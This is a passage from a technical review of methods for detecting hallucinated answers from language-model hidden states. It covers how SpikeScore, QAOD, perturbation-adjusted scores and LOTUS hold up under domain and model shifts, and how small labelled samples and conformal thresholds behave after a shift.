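| SpikeScore from perplexity | 0.679 | 0.716 | 0.674 | 0.711 |
| SpikeScore from SAPLMA's network | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

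SpikeScore has a clear lead on two models and almost none on the other two. The version based on perplexity needs no labels and beats plain perplexity by 0.06 to 0.08, so the jumps themselves contain information about errors. But the model has to write 19 more replies one after another, because each depends on the ones before it. The baselines also don't include sequence probability.

The ICR probe's result needs confirmation. In *OpenHalDet*, which used the same four models, this probe scored only 0.58 to 0.61 on question answering even though it was trained and tested on the same datasets, while SAPLMA scored 0.74 to 0.81. A distribution shift should not improve a probe's score, so differences in the implementations, labels or datasets probably explain much of the contrast. For the same reason, PRISM's gains in its own paper can't be compared with SpikeScore's.

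Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a wrong answer has a higher SpikeScore than a right one with a probability of at least 0.775. One condition is that the average SpikeScore of wrong answers is at least twice that of right ones. They verified the conditions on their test datasets, but the conditions may not hold on a new task.

### Removing what an answer shares with its question

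An answer's hidden state also contains information about the question and its subject, which a probe can mistake for a sign of correctness. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, remove part of it with question-answer orthogonal decomposition (QAOD). If h_Q is the hidden state at the end of the question and h_A the one at the end of the answer, the probe reads

v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] h_Q

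With h_Q = (2, 0) and h_A = (3, 1), this leaves (0, 1), the part of the answer's vector perpendicular to the question's. QAOD then uses labelled training answers to select the layers and individual vector entries that separate right answers from wrong ones, and a small neural network turns those entries into an error score. The calculation adds about 2% to the time needed to write the answer.

Yao and colleagues trained detectors on three sets of general questions (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table gives AUROC on BioASQ. SINdex samples ten answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

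| Score | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA's network, general training | 0.592 | 0.568 | 0.553 | 0.636 |
| QAOD, general training | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.775 |
| QAOD, trained on BioASQ | 0.746 | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| SINdex, no training | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.805 | 0.814 |

QAOD's score fell by only about 0.02 when it was trained on general questions, much less than for most transferred probes. SINdex still scored higher on all four models without any training, but it requires far more computation.

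Much of QAOD's success may come from recognising difficult questions. A probe given only the question scored 0.711 for Qwen3 14B and 0.730 for Qwen3 30B. Yao and colleagues tested a single shift, between sets of factual questions, with one training run per detector. SpikeScore was tested on shifts between trivia and maths, so the two methods' similar AUROCs don't show that they are equally robust.

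### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats and colleagues reduced the effect of the subject by comparing an answer with altered copies of itself. Their adjusted score is how many standard deviations the answer's score is above the copies' average. Suppose higher scores suggest errors, and scores are usually around 5 for multiplication and around 3 for history (invented figures). A right product with a score of 4.8 would look worse than a wrong date with a score of 3.1. If the product's copies average 5.0 and the date's copies average 3.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the adjusted scores are −2 for the product and +1 for the date, so the wrong date now looks worse.

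The adjustment improves detection by more than aligning the subjects would. For small errors, it reaches an AUROC of 0.96 on the mixed questions, which is higher than the raw hidden score reached on any single subject (0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on history and 0.51 on counting). The copies probably help because they turn detection into a choice between candidates. In an example from a presentation by Yeats and colleagues, the answer 12 to "What is 4 x 3?" is compared with 13, 9 and 15.

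The method needs six extra passes and a way to find the answer within the text, which may require another language model. The test used prepared answers with fixed sentence patterns, so it was much easier than testing transfer from trivia to summaries.

### Carrying a detector to another model

A detector can also fail because the model changes. The hidden states of two models can differ in size, and even when the sizes match, the same position in the vector represents different things in each model. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) addresses this with a method called LOTUS.

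For nine middle layers, LOTUS records the highest, nearly highest and nearly lowest value that each number in the hidden state takes over the answer's tokens, and similar figures for the changes between layers. It arranges them in matrices X with one row per layer and compresses each matrix to

G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

The matrices U_L and U_F combine layers and hidden-state numbers to keep as much of the variation as possible, and fitting them requires no labels. This reduces each answer to 896 numbers, whichever model wrote it. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, then learns from labelled answers which values indicate an error.

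Sharma and colleagues move the classifier to a new model by fitting a linear mapping from the new model's 896 numbers to the old model's, using unlabeled paired responses. The table gives AUROC on the new model.

| Old model → new model | Dataset | Trained on new model | Transferred with mapping | Transferred without mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
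| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3.1 8B | TyDi QA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Qwen2.5 7B | TyDi QA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

The mapping recovers most of the performance that would otherwise be lost when the model changes. The transferred detectors also separated right from wrong answers to the same question, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85, so they do more than recognise hard questions. However, the dataset stayed the same in every test, and Sharma and colleagues make no claim about other subjects or languages. LOTUS removes the need to label answers again when a service switches models, but it does not address the shifts in ProbeDrift.

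### What a small labelled sample can do

None of these methods warns its user when it has stopped working, but even a small labelled sample from the new domain can reveal this. Suppose someone labels 100 new answers and finds n₁ = 30 wrong and n₀ = 70 right. If the detector is useless, its measured AUROC will still vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard error of

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)] = 0.063

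About 95% of useless detectors would therefore score between 0.38 and 0.62. A measured AUROC of 0.80 would be strong evidence that the detector works on the new domain, 0.60 would be inconclusive, and 0.20 would mean it ranks answers backwards. If only 5 of the 100 answers were wrong, the range would widen to 0.24–0.76, so rare errors require a larger sample. The same 100 answers can also show whether sequence probability would do better.

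A sample can also provide a new threshold. Azaria and Mitchell needed only about 75 labelled claims to find one that noticeably raised SAPLMA's accuracy. Still, if the new threshold catches 27 of the 30 wrong answers in the sample, it could easily catch anywhere from 73% to 96% of wrong answers in future.

A logistic regression with the error score as its only input can convert scores into probabilities of error. This can correct a detector that is overconfident on the new domain, but it does not improve the ranking of the answers. If the detector were useless, every answer would get a probability of about 30%. Improving the ranking requires learning new weights. A probe with 4,096 weights is hard to fit with 100 labels, so learning how to weight two or three existing scores is more realistic. A fair test of any of these adjustments needs labelled answers that were not used to fit it.

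### Why a conformal guarantee weakens

Conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps the probability of a chosen kind of mistake within a limit, however the scores are distributed. For example, a service might want to accept at most 10% of wrong answers. It collects 99 wrong answers, sorts their error scores, and accepts a new answer only if its score is below the tenth lowest. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined list (ignoring ties). The service accepts it only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10%.

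The limit would hold even with a useless detector, but the service would then also reject about 90% of the right answers. The limit is an average over all questions, so the service could accept 2% of wrong answers about geography and 30% of those about medicine.

After a shift, a new wrong answer is no longer equally likely to take each place. If wrong answers on the new task tend to have low scores, 40% of them might fall below the old threshold, and the service would accept all of those. In general, if α is the intended limit, then

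probability of accepting a wrong answer ≤ α + d

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions of wrong-answer scores give to any range or set of scores. With α = 0.10 and d = 0.30, the limit rises to 40%. Nobody can calculate d without wrong answers from the new task. The combined test by Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, which limits false alarms by comparing new questions with ones the model answers correctly, depends on a similar match between old and new data.

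If only the mix of questions has changed, one can give more weight to calibration answers that resemble the new ones. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between scores and correctness is the same on both tasks. But that relation changes when each task has its own direction or a probe relies on a by-product.

Calibrating on answers from the new domain is safer. A 10% limit requires at least nine wrong answers, and finding nine means labelling about 180 answers if 5% of the model's answers are wrong. With only nine, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and a threshold that depends on a single answer may reject many right ones.
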